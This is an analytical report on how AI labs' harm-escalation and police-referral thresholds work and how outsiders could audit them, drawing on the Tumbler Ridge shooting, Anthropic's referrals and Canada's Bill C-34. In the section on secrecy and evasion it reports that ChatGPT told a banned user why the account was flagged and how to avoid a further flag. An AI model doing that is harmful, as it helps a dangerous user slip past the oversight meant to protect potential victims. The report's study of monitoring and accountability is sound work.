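# How outsiders can check an AI lab's harm-escalation thresholds without revealing them to evaders

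## How labs escalate dangerous conversations, and what an outside check must show

Companies that run AI chatbots scan conversations for signs that a user may be planning serious harm. Software flags conversations, people read some of them, and in a small share of cases the company closes the account or contacts the police. Passing a conversation or an account up this chain is called escalation, and the rule for when to do so is the escalation threshold. The threshold may be a numerical cut-off on a score or a set of written criteria that people apply. The last step, in which the company voluntarily reports a user to the police, is called a police referral.

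Labs publish only part of these rules, because someone who means harm could use the exact thresholds to stay below them. This secrecy also prevents anyone outside the company from telling whether staff follow the rules or whether the rules are any good. This became a public dispute after the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

### From flag to police referral

OpenAI described its escalation process in an April 2026 post, *Our commitment to community safety*. Automated systems monitor both what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Cases can also come from user reports and external notices, which OpenAI lists alongside its own detection in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

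Trained staff then read the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, since a message that seems harmless alone can belong to a worrying pattern. They may dismiss the case, lower its priority as low risk, find a violation, or pass it on for a more detailed human review. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once, and it may ban the person's other accounts and watch for new ones. The user can appeal. Most bans for violence remain between the company and the user.

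In a limited number of cases, OpenAI's staff see signs of serious real-world harm, investigate further and assess the level of risk "using structured criteria". Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It deliberately keeps the criteria flexible because a user planning violence may never state the target, means and timing.

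So the chain contains at least two very different thresholds. A ban depends on what the user has already done, which staff can compare with a published policy, while a referral depends on a forecast of what the user will do next.

OpenAI has since added steps below police referral, the highest step. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats. OpenAI counted more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that it did not give the number of users or conversations behind them.

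### Why people sit inside the threshold

A detector can flag a conversation that contains no real threat (a false alarm) or fail to flag one that does (a missed case). Because real threats are so rare, most flags from even a very good detector are false alarms.

In an invented example, users hold 100 million conversations, and 100 of them are real threats. A detector catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It catches 99 threats and misses one, but it also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in a thousand is a real threat.

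The general formula is short. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are real threats, *s* the share of threats that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The share of flags that are real is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is one in a million, almost all flags are false alarms. For even half of the flags to be real, *f* would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

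In this example, a lab that sent every flag straight to the police would report about a thousand harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Moving the cut-off changes the proportions but does not remove the problem. The table adds two more invented settings of the same detector.

| Cut-off (invented figures) | Threats caught | Threats missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
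|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Middle | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 10,000 | 1 in 126 |

Moving from the middle setting to the high one means a stranger reads 90,000 fewer harmless conversations, but 19 more threats are missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad one missed threat is compared with many intrusions, which can't be determined from the detector's properties.

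A lab uses human review to cut 100,000 flags to a number it could responsibly take to the police. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers clear 99% of the false alarms and wrongly dismiss 5% of the real threats. At the middle setting, the first review leaves about 1,000 harmless conversations and 94 threats. A second, deeper review with the same error rates leaves about 10 harmless conversations and 89 threats. Together, the two reviews dismiss ten threats that the software had caught. These results are optimistic because they assume that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, when a dark joke that fools one reviewer may well fool the next.

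The working threshold for a police referral therefore combines the cut-off with the reviewers' judgement. OpenAI explains its review stage by saying that automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, a filing under the EU's law on online platforms, describes human oversight as a guard against "erroneous or disproportionate outcomes". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in law enforcement without human review.

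OpenAI's April description gives no error rates for detecting violence, but some figures exist for detecting images of child sexual abuse. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new classifier for these images in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct. At one early partner, fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

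Those rates are far better than one in a thousand, but they do not apply to threats of violence. A reviewer can usually tell what an image shows by looking at it, but cannot tell from reading a conversation whether its author will act.

### What a lab can keep secret

A lab's threshold for escalating a conversation involves four separate things that the lab can publish or hide, and OpenAI has disclosed a different amount about each.

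OpenAI names the types of tool it uses, but it says least about the signals they look for and leaves them out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not define "warning signs" when it announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously after such signs in recent chats. The April description also omits the numerical cut-off, although that number would mean little to anyone who could not see how the system scores a conversation.

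The written criteria are partly public. The *Usage policies* prohibit threats, intimidation and terrorism, and the published standard for referrals is "imminent and credible". The April post does not include the structured criteria that investigators apply between these two standards. Published policies may also leave out parts of the internal ones. When OpenAI released teen-safety policies for other developers to use, it cautioned that they "do not reflect the full extent" of its internal policies or safeguards.

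Too few reviewers can raise a lab's escalation threshold even if the cut-off and written criteria stay the same, an effect that is easy to overlook. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that conversations about planned harm to others go to "a small team" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). The April 2026 post refers to "trained personnel". Neither description includes the number of reviewers. At five minutes per flag, the 100,000 flags in the invented example would take about 8,300 hours to review, or 52 people working full time for four weeks. If the lab employs half that many, half the flags wait or lapse.

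### The evader and the lab

An outside check has to hold up against two parties who want opposite things from it.

An evader is a user who intends harm and chooses what to type, or which account to use, to stay below the threshold. Evaders can learn from whatever a lab publishes and from how it reacts to them. A user who is warned, banned or has a chat ended learns that something crossed a line. Being fair to innocent users can give evaders more information. OpenAI may send a user "details and reasons" for an enforcement decision, which a wrongly banned person needs for an appeal but an evader can also study.

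The lab itself may also fail to follow its own rule, even without bad faith. Reviewers cost money, and a busy team can slip into dismissing doubtful cases. Labs also face pressure from both sides. Users were "incensed", in Al-Sibai's word, to learn that OpenAI reports some conversations to the police, but a lab that stays silent before an attack can expect blame. In response, a lab might report too few people or too many, rewrite its rule after an embarrassing case, or show inspectors only the files it handled well. A check that relies on the lab's word doesn't protect against any of these failures.

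Outsiders also cannot freely test the system themselves. The *Usage policies* prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", so a researcher who tested the threshold with invented threats would risk losing their account. The ban is understandable, since a researcher and an evader look much the same to the lab. But it means that independent tests of the threshold need the lab's permission.

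### What an outsider may want shown

A lab might have to prove four things: that it fixed its escalation rule in advance, that it follows the rule, that its records are complete, and that the rule is good enough. It can meet some of these requirements and fail others, for instance by consistently applying a useless rule.

Fixing the rule in advance matters because a lab that writes its rule after the event can make it fit any decision. OpenAI rightly revises its escalation criteria in response to observed usage, new risks and expert advice, but outsiders need a dated record of which version applied when. OpenAI keeps one for its public rules, in a changelog that goes back to 2021. For a secret rule, a lab could publish a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that hides the text but exposes any later change to it.

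Adherence means that the lab applies its rule to the cases the rule covers. If the rule is a cut-off applied by software, a zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the lab followed it without revealing anything else. If the rule is a set of written criteria, someone has to judge the same files again and compare the results. OpenAI's flexible criteria make this comparison less conclusive, because two careful readers can disagree on whether a risk is "imminent" and their disagreement does not prove that anyone broke the rule. A finding of adherence also tells outsiders less when the criteria are looser.

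An outside check must show that a lab's records are complete. If the lab gives an inspector 200 referral files and the inspector finds that every case was handled well, the inspector still knows nothing about the cases that staff read and dismissed, where the worst failures would be. To rule out such failures, the inspector needs the number of cases at every step of the chain and a way to confirm that the lab has not removed any.

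Adequacy is whether the rule, if followed, catches enough real danger without flagging too many innocent people. It is the hardest to show, because missed threats are much harder to find than false alarms. In the invented example, an inspector can measure the false-alarm rate in a few weeks by checking 1,000 randomly chosen flags, about 999 of which will be false alarms. But the one missed threat is among 99.9 million unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 of them has about one chance in 10,000 of including it. Even at the high cut-off, which misses 20 threats, the chance of finding any is only about one in 500. Evidence about missed threats has to come from other sources, such as planted test cases or past attacks.

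Referrals are also hard to score. If the police visit a user and no attack follows, either the referral prevented one or the user was never going to attack, and the lab's records will often look the same in both cases.

### Why the evidence is dangerous to publish

Any fact that lets an outsider test the rule may also help an evader find its threshold. With the written criteria, citizens can judge whether the standard is reasonable, but evaders can also learn what reviewers look for. Dismissed cases are the best evidence of whether staff dismiss too much, but an evader who obtained them would have examples of what gets through. Test results broken down by type of threat would show both critics and evaders where the detector is weak.

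Some facts are safer to publish than others. An overall catch rate helps outsiders judge whether detection is adequate but gives evaders very little information about which cases it misses. OpenAI published a model card for its image classifier, a document describing how the model was built and how it performs, with a section on precision in live use. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers. Outsiders can see the performance figures, but OpenAI offers the classifier itself only to vetted organisations, which limits who can probe it.

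The risk of disclosure depends as much on who sees the material as on what it contains. A confidential auditor is an outside body that sees the secret rule and the records but publishes only its conclusions. Showing a case file to such an auditor is far less risky than putting it on a website, but the public must then trust the auditor. Any check can therefore be judged by what the lab showed, to whom, and what an evader could learn from it. By that measure, OpenAI's published referral standard, "imminent and credible", is very safe but not very informative. It reveals little that an evader could not have guessed, and it gives an outsider almost nothing to test.

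## Police referrals at OpenAI and Anthropic: what outsiders could check

In June 2025 OpenAI reviewed a ChatGPT account, closed it and decided not to call the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Outsiders learned almost everything they know about that decision after the attack, from journalists, a letter to a Canadian minister and lawsuits. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has instead drawn attention for reporting some of its users.

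### The account OpenAI banned

According to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's software flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the account warranted a police referral (O'Leary, 2026).

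About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but accounts differ on who decided against it. Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders judged the case below the threshold, while Fortune (2026) attributed the decision to the group of employees. Families of the victims have since sued. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, the executive the investigators report to, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role.

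The families and OpenAI disagree about whether the company followed its own standard, which requires a threat to be both credible and imminent. Even if the investigators did find the threat credible, OpenAI could have followed its rule by concluding that nothing pointed to an attack soon. To settle this, an outsider would need the rule as it stood in June 2025, any written recommendation from the investigators, and a record of who had the authority to overrule them. None of these is public.

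OpenAI banned the account, and Van Rootselaar opened another. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were hurt, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

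It is still unclear whether OpenAI's software ever flagged the second account. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones editor who reviewed large parts of both accounts, asked the company and got no answer, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. If the software flagged nothing, the detector failed. If it did, either nobody read the flag or a reviewer dismissed it without recognising the user. OpenAI's statement that it did not know about the second account fits all three possibilities, and each would need a different fix.

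### What OpenAI changed in its criteria

After the Wall Street Journal broke the story in February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Osman (2026), in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, reported that he wanted the team to explain the company's threshold for escalating threats. According to The Logic, he found the company's protocols lacking. O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting.

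In it, O’Leary presented two parts of the referral process as recent changes: the flexible criteria, which do not require a user to state the target, means and timing, and the help from mental-health and behavioural experts. O’Leary wrote that under the revised protocol, OpenAI would refer the account from June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

OpenAI has described its old rule in two ways, so it is hard to tell how far the rule moved. O'Leary wrote that reviewers in June 2025 had not identified "credible and imminent planning". A company spokesperson, quoted by The Decoder, gave the standard as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Planning is the narrower test, since a person can be dangerous without planning anything in a chat. If the old rule required planning, OpenAI has widened it considerably, but if it already covered risk, the company has mostly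 changed what reviewers may infer from an incomplete conversation. If OpenAI had published a commitment to its rule in June 2025, it could now release the old text and prove that it was the version in force.

OpenAI published neither the old criteria nor the new ones. O'Leary did not explain how reviewers should rate a conversation that includes no target, means or timing, or who makes the final decision. The letter also left out the automated systems' cut-offs, although O'Leary promised that the company would reassess them periodically.

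OpenAI has also not said when it changed the criteria, and the date may matter more than the wording. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the work with outside experts had begun "several months ago", probably before the shooting. If the looser criteria were also in use before the shooting, OpenAI already held a file that would have gone to the police under its new rule, and there is no sign that anyone went back to it. This is an inference from one vague phrase, but the company could confirm or refute it by giving a date, which would not help an evader.

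The claim that OpenAI "would refer" the account today is also difficult to check, because anyone who reads the June conversations knowing what followed will see danger in them. A fairer test would remove the names, mix the file with a hundred other old cases that contained violent talk, and give them all to reviewers who did not know which was which. The new criteria would look well targeted if the reviewers referred the June file and five others, but if they referred ninety others, OpenAI would be catching this attacker only by reporting almost everyone who talks about violence.

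### The look-back and the safety institute

Solomon asked for something close to that test. After a video call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March 2026, the minister announced that Altman had agreed to have OpenAI review previously flagged conversations and report to the RCMP any that met the new standard. When BetaKit asked OpenAI for its account, a spokesperson confirmed that the company was strengthening its referral criteria but did not confirm the review of old cases, so the only evidence of that promise is the minister's statement (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

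A look-back at dismissed cases could reveal a lot at little risk. Suppose OpenAI announced that it had reread 5,000 dismissed Canadian cases and that 40 met the new standard. Those invented figures would measure how far the threshold had moved and would be almost useless to an evader. They would be reliable only if the search was thorough, and OpenAI would be searching its own records for mistakes that could be used in a lawsuit as evidence that the old rule was too strict. Someone outside the company would have to confirm that the 5,000 included every dismissed Canadian case. Old cases also fit the standard badly, because a threat made a year ago is hard to call imminent even if the person is still dangerous.

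The other check was a review by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI had promised a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and users who return after a ban, and Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the report and advise his office. Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* reports that on 10 April he said the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, and that "we will get accountability". The institute does not appear to have published its report by early December 2026.

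This is the closest any check on OpenAI's referrals has come to a confidential audit, because the company showed its protocols to a public body without revealing them to evaders. But Solomon did not mention case files. With the protocols alone, the institute could judge whether the criteria are sensible and, by keeping a copy, detect later changes. It could not find out whether staff followed the criteria in June 2025 or how many similar cases they dismissed.

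A confidential auditor also has to publish its conclusions. Until the institute does so, the public has to rely on a minister's assurance instead of a company's. The institute's advice goes to Solomon's office, and he is not a neutral reader of the results. He had told OpenAI to "protect our children or the hammer comes down", as iNFOnews.ca reported.

### What the lawsuits have brought out

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and people present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints in September. Later that month British Columbia also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province wants its costs back and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that suggest violence, according to a Korean lawyer's column on the case (정, 2026, *오픈AI의 총기폭력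 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*). The plaintiffs are also demanding OpenAI's internal records of the decision. They have an advantage over reporters because a court can order the company to hand these over.

So far the litigation has revealed more about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations than about OpenAI's rule for referring users to police. OpenAI wanted the chat logs kept secret, citing the police investigation, provincial privacy law and a US statute on stored communications. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three grounds on 3 December. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December with narrow redactions. The court is handling the complete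 logs separately, and the two sides still have to propose what should stay sealed.

The redactions cover references to third parties and practical guidance on making weapons, but not information that might help someone infer the escalation threshold. A reader could in principle compare the messages that preceded the ban with later ones that drew no response. The risk seems modest, because the logs come from one user and OpenAI has since changed its criteria. But nobody appears to have raised it with the court, and releasing many users' logs would be riskier.

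On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. OpenAI denies that it has a duty like that of a psychotherapist, who may have to warn someone whom a patient seriously threatens, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

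Those figures support OpenAI's claim that the chatbot often declined to cooperate, but they also mean that OpenAI's own software produced 1,800 signs that something might be wrong. A refusal is not a flag, because the model refuses many harmless requests and a separate system monitors accounts. But an outsider checking the threshold would want to know whether repeated refusals count towards a flag, and how many of these refusals reached a human reviewer.

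Lawsuits provide a detailed record of a threat that the lab did not refer, which is otherwise very hard to get. They are a poor guide to the rest of the system because each of these cases began with an attack, so the court will not see the thousands of people who wrote something similar and hurt nobody. If the judge accepts that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the cases could also end before the plaintiffs obtain the decision records.

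정 advised other companies to settle in advance who decides on a referral and by what criteria, then store the reasons and approvals in a form that nobody can alter. If OpenAI had kept such a record in June 2025, the dispute over who overruled whom could be settled quickly.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Its policy on government requests has a narrower exception, for an emergency that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death", as quoted in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). The privacy policy also covers damage to property and does not require the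 harm to be imminent. Neither policy commits Anthropic to report anyone, so it is hard to see how an outsider could catch the company breaking them by staying silent.

Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complained that these policies leave out who makes the decision, how quickly, against what threshold, and what happens to the conversations that fall short. Brinsa drew on *AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*, a November 2026 paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In it, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta disclose about violent content, including on their websites. Anyone can do such a study without a lab's permission, and it gives evaders nothing they could not already read. It can establish whether a company has published a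 threshold, but not whether the staff follow one.

Most evidence of what Anthropic's staff do has come from the police. On 1 December Brinsa counted two referrals, one in San Francisco and one in Florida. A week later, The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) described police records that the San Francisco Standard had reviewed. According to these records, Anthropic had reported threats to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, and five of the reports concerned messages in Claude conversations or its customer support chat. News coverage until then had missed most of these reports. The table lists the cases with the most detail.

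| Case (2026) | What the user wrote | Anthropic staff's view | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, user in Oklahoma | Would come to the office with a pistol, after a dispute over a refund | Credible, because of a history of violence | Police report; the user kept his account |
| July, San Francisco | Would bomb the headquarters that afternoon | Not credible, since no attack had occurred | Police report the next day |
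| August, San Francisco | Had bought a rifle and named the chief executive as the target | One employee was not personally worried but wanted the incident on record | Police report and ban; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
| September, Florida | Would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, then had a new gun | Severe enough to report | Arrest and a felony charge |
| South Korea, news report in December | Threatened the headquarters | Not public | Police visit, which found nothing dangerous |

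In the August case, a company spokesperson told the Standard, "This is our safeguards process working as intended." Outsiders cannot test that claim without knowing what Anthropic intended. The user wrote the threat on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic contacted the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Staff may have thought an attack was imminent and still waited days, or they may have applied a looser standard than the emergency one. Perhaps nobody read the flag until after the weekend, in which case staffing determined when the threat was escalated. Anthropic could clear this up by releasing the times of the flag, the review and the call.

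The Florida case shows most clearly how a flagged message reaches the police. According to the arrest report, as Constantin described it, Anthropic's system looked for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and a human team then read the messages because they were so severe. The team reported them, and deputies arrested the woman at her home. She told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary". Dellinger noted that the charge carries up to 15 years in prison. The arrest report shows that these stages exist and roughly how they connect, but contains little that an evader could not have guessed.

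The San Francisco records are harder to interpret. All nine reports concerned threats against Anthropic's own people and offices, and a company may report such threats for the same reasons as anyone else, including to have them on file. Anthropic handed over names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses even where its own security staff doubted the threat, but that doesn't establish that its threshold for threats against outsiders is much lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025. Only the Florida case involved a threat to outsiders, and one case cannot show whether Anthropic is as quick to report those.

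The Oklahoma case also suggests that a police report is not always a step beyond a ban. Anthropic reported the man to the police but let him keep his account, while OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar and told no one. An auditor who sampled only banned accounts would have missed the Oklahoma man.

In the South Korean case, Anthropic forwarded the user's messages and data to the FBI, and police in South Korea visited him, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). The local police know more about the outcome of such a visit than Anthropic does. Unless they report back, neither Anthropic nor its auditors can learn from its false alarms.

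### An arrest in Brazil

An OpenAI referral led to a much longer detention in Brazil. Rijo, relaying a BBC report via a Kyrgyz news site, described the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before a court released him on 13 August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

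His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the file was incomplete, and no count of cases would reveal the omission. A chatbot's replies can change the meaning of a user's messages. A user who writes about killing someone may be continuing a story that the chatbot helped to write, or may be ignoring its repeated pleas to stop. A judge who sees only the user's messages cannot tell which. The missing replies could also embarrass OpenAI, because they would show whether ChatGPT had encouraged the man.

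OpenAI itself made a similar complaint in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, where it accused the plaintiffs of quoting Van Rootselaar's conversations selectively. Both defendants would benefit from a rule that any referral must include the full exchange, or at least that the lab must preserve it for the defence. An auditor could check compliance by opening a random sample of referral files, without knowing the threshold.

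When OpenAI announced its referral count for the third quarter of 2026, it said the referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to a report of the Brazilian arrest. If the man was released at the end of the 54 days, his detention began around 20 June, before that quarter started. He denies the accusation, and his detention shows only that Brazilian authorities took OpenAI's information seriously, though the case may still be a success.

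### Privacy, false alarms and evasion

Labs have good reasons to want discretion over when they call the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI must protect the privacy of the vast majority of its users, who do nothing wrong. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy, and that people would hesitate to have Google monitor emails and report on them. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison with email because chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive" and can therefore make a dangerous person worse. Mac's point is a strong argument for holding labs responsible for what their chatbots write. It is a weaker answer to Geist, because a stranger who reads a private conversation intrudes on it regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

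False alarms can do serious harm too. The man in the August case said he had been joking, and the woman in Florida faces a felony charge over what she called a diary. A company that responded to Tumbler Ridge by reporting everything would produce many more such cases. The law may also discourage companies from looking for danger. As 정 pointed out, a company that looks and finds it may carry more liability than one that never looked. If a court punished OpenAI for its June 2025 review, other labs might review less.

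The Tumbler Ridge case both supports and undermines the argument that thresholds should stay secret to prevent evasion. Follman reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar why OpenAI had flagged the first account and how to avoid another flag. A banned user did try to learn from the ban, but the user learned from ChatGPT itself, and keeping the criteria from the public did not prevent that. OpenAI also told the court that Van Rootselaar disliked later updates, talked of switching to another company's model and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. OpenAI cannot apply its threshold to a user who leaves, even if the threshold is secret.

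The families and ministers object most to OpenAI making the decision alone and then judging its own conduct. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines the safety systems except "the same people who make money from it". The labs' reasons for discretion, privacy and the risk of evasion, justify keeping case files and detection signals from the public, but they do not explain why OpenAI should withhold the date on which it changed its criteria or the job title of the person who can overrule an investigator. Whether to publish the criteria themselves is a harder question, because reviewers need room for judgement and evaders would read whatever OpenAI published. The criteria are the subject of Canada's Bill C-34.

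## Canada's Bill C-34: publishing the criteria for calling the police

On 10 June 2026 Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34*, the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would make AI companies publish their criteria for calling the police but would not oblige them to call. Ministers had resisted pressure after Tumbler Ridge to make reports to the police mandatory, a decision Geist (2026) approved of in *Everything All At Once*. The bill would also set up a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and require labs to tell it more than they tell the public.

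### Two duties for chatbots

The chatbot rules would apply to services above a user threshold that cabinet has yet to set, and to smaller ones that cabinet considers a significant risk. To be covered, a system must also be "capable" of simulating a sustained human-like relationship. Geist pointed out that this test ignores a system's purpose, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all qualify.

Section 51 requires the service to "immediately interrupt" a conversation if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. It must then direct the user to a crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them talk to a human being.

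The word "immediately" leaves no time for the human review that labs use to remove false alarms. A service using the hypothetical detector that catches 99 threats and wrongly flags 100,000 harmless conversations would interrupt all 100,000. That may be acceptable, since an interruption harms an innocent user far less than a visit from the police. But evaders would also learn that something they typed had triggered a crisis message, though the trigger for that message may be much lower than the lab's threshold for a police referral.

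Section 58 requires the operator of each service to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan must include information about "the criteria and processes, if any, that the operator applies" when deciding whether to notify the RCMP or another police force. The requirement applies to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. If the operator has notified the police, the plan must also give the number of notifications, the name of each agency and the circumstances.

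The bill's phrase does not mention imminence. OpenAI refers a user to police only when the risk is imminent and credible, so its plan would have to explain how reviewers decide which worrying users to report. The company's June 2025 decision involved a user it found worrying but did not judge to meet that standard.

The words "if any" mean that a lab would not need to have criteria. A lab that never called the police, or left each case to a manager's instinct, could write that in its plan and comply with section 58. It would still face some pressure to change. The Commission must issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP. The minister must also launch a review, within three years of the relevant section taking effect, that recommends whether to make notification compulsory.

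The Commission might have a quicker route to a compulsory rule. Section 52 lets it prescribe measures for when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and the wording does not exclude a referral procedure. But a court might well object that Parliament would be unlikely to schedule a review of mandatory reporting if it had already let the Commission impose it.

### What labs could leave out of the public version

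A lab's public plan must not contain "any information about the circumstances in which a law enforcement agency was notified". It must also omit "any other information regarding the notification of a law enforcement agency" about such content "if disclosure of the information could prejudice a criminal investigation", even if no investigation has begun.

The ban on describing circumstances is absolute, so the public would never learn from a plan what a referred user had written. It is much less clear whether the other rule covers the escalation threshold. If "the notification" means a particular report to the police, the rule does not cover a lab's general criteria for reporting. If it means the practice of notifying, the lab must withhold any part of those criteria that could prejudice an investigation.

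Even on that wider reading, the clause doesn't easily cover the usual worry about evasion. An evader who stays below the threshold prevents an investigation from ever starting. The clause protects investigations that have not begun, but it is a stretch to include those that never will. But "could prejudice" is an easy test to meet, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving out anything doubtful. The best argument against withholding the criteria altogether is that section 58 specifically requires them in a plan that the lab must publish. An exclusion that removed them would defeat that requirement.

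Labs could more easily withhold the more technical parts of the rule, because they would not have to publish trade secrets, or technical and commercial information "that is confidential and that is treated consistently in a confidential manner". A numerical cut-off or a list of the signals a classifier uses fits that description. Written criteria are harder to describe as technical, though a lab might call them commercial.

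The table shows how the clauses would probably apply to each part of a lab's rule and records.

| Item | Version for the Commission | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Required, at least in summary | Probably required |
| Numerical cut-off | Required if the Commission asks for that detail | The lab can probably withhold it |
| List of warning signals | Required if the Commission asks for that detail | The lab can probably withhold it, and may have to |
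| Number of referrals and agencies notified | Required | Required unless it could prejudice an investigation |
| Circumstances of referrals | Required, without personal information | Prohibited |
| Flags that staff dismissed | Not listed | Not listed |

The lab would decide what to cut from the public version, and nobody would have to approve the cuts before publication. A lab often won't know whether the police are investigating someone, and the bill doesn't require it to ask them. The Commission could compare the public version with the full one and order the lab to restore anything it had no grounds to remove. Readers could not make that comparison, and the lab would not have to mark where it had cut something.

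The bill also requires "information respecting" the criteria, which may be less than the criteria themselves. A lab might offer a one-paragraph summary, not much longer than the standard OpenAI already publishes. Outsiders would have little to test in such a summary, though it would also reveal little to evaders. The Commission could prevent such a brief disclosure with a regulation specifying what the plan must contain.

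### What the Commission could check

The Commission could demand much more than the labs publish. Its inspectors could require anyone with a relevant document to hand it over, and could enter premises with the occupant's consent or a warrant. Remote access to a computer system would count as entry. The Commission could also summon witnesses and question them under oath. By contrast, Canada's AI minister mentioned only "protocols" when he described what the Canadian AI Safety Institute had received from OpenAI.

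However, inspectors could use these powers only to check compliance with the Act, which does not require a lab to follow its own referral criteria. They could check whether it does so only indirectly. The plan must describe the criteria that the lab "applies", and the bill prohibits false or misleading statements to the Commission. A lab that submitted one rule and followed another would violate that prohibition, even though it had no duty to refer anyone.

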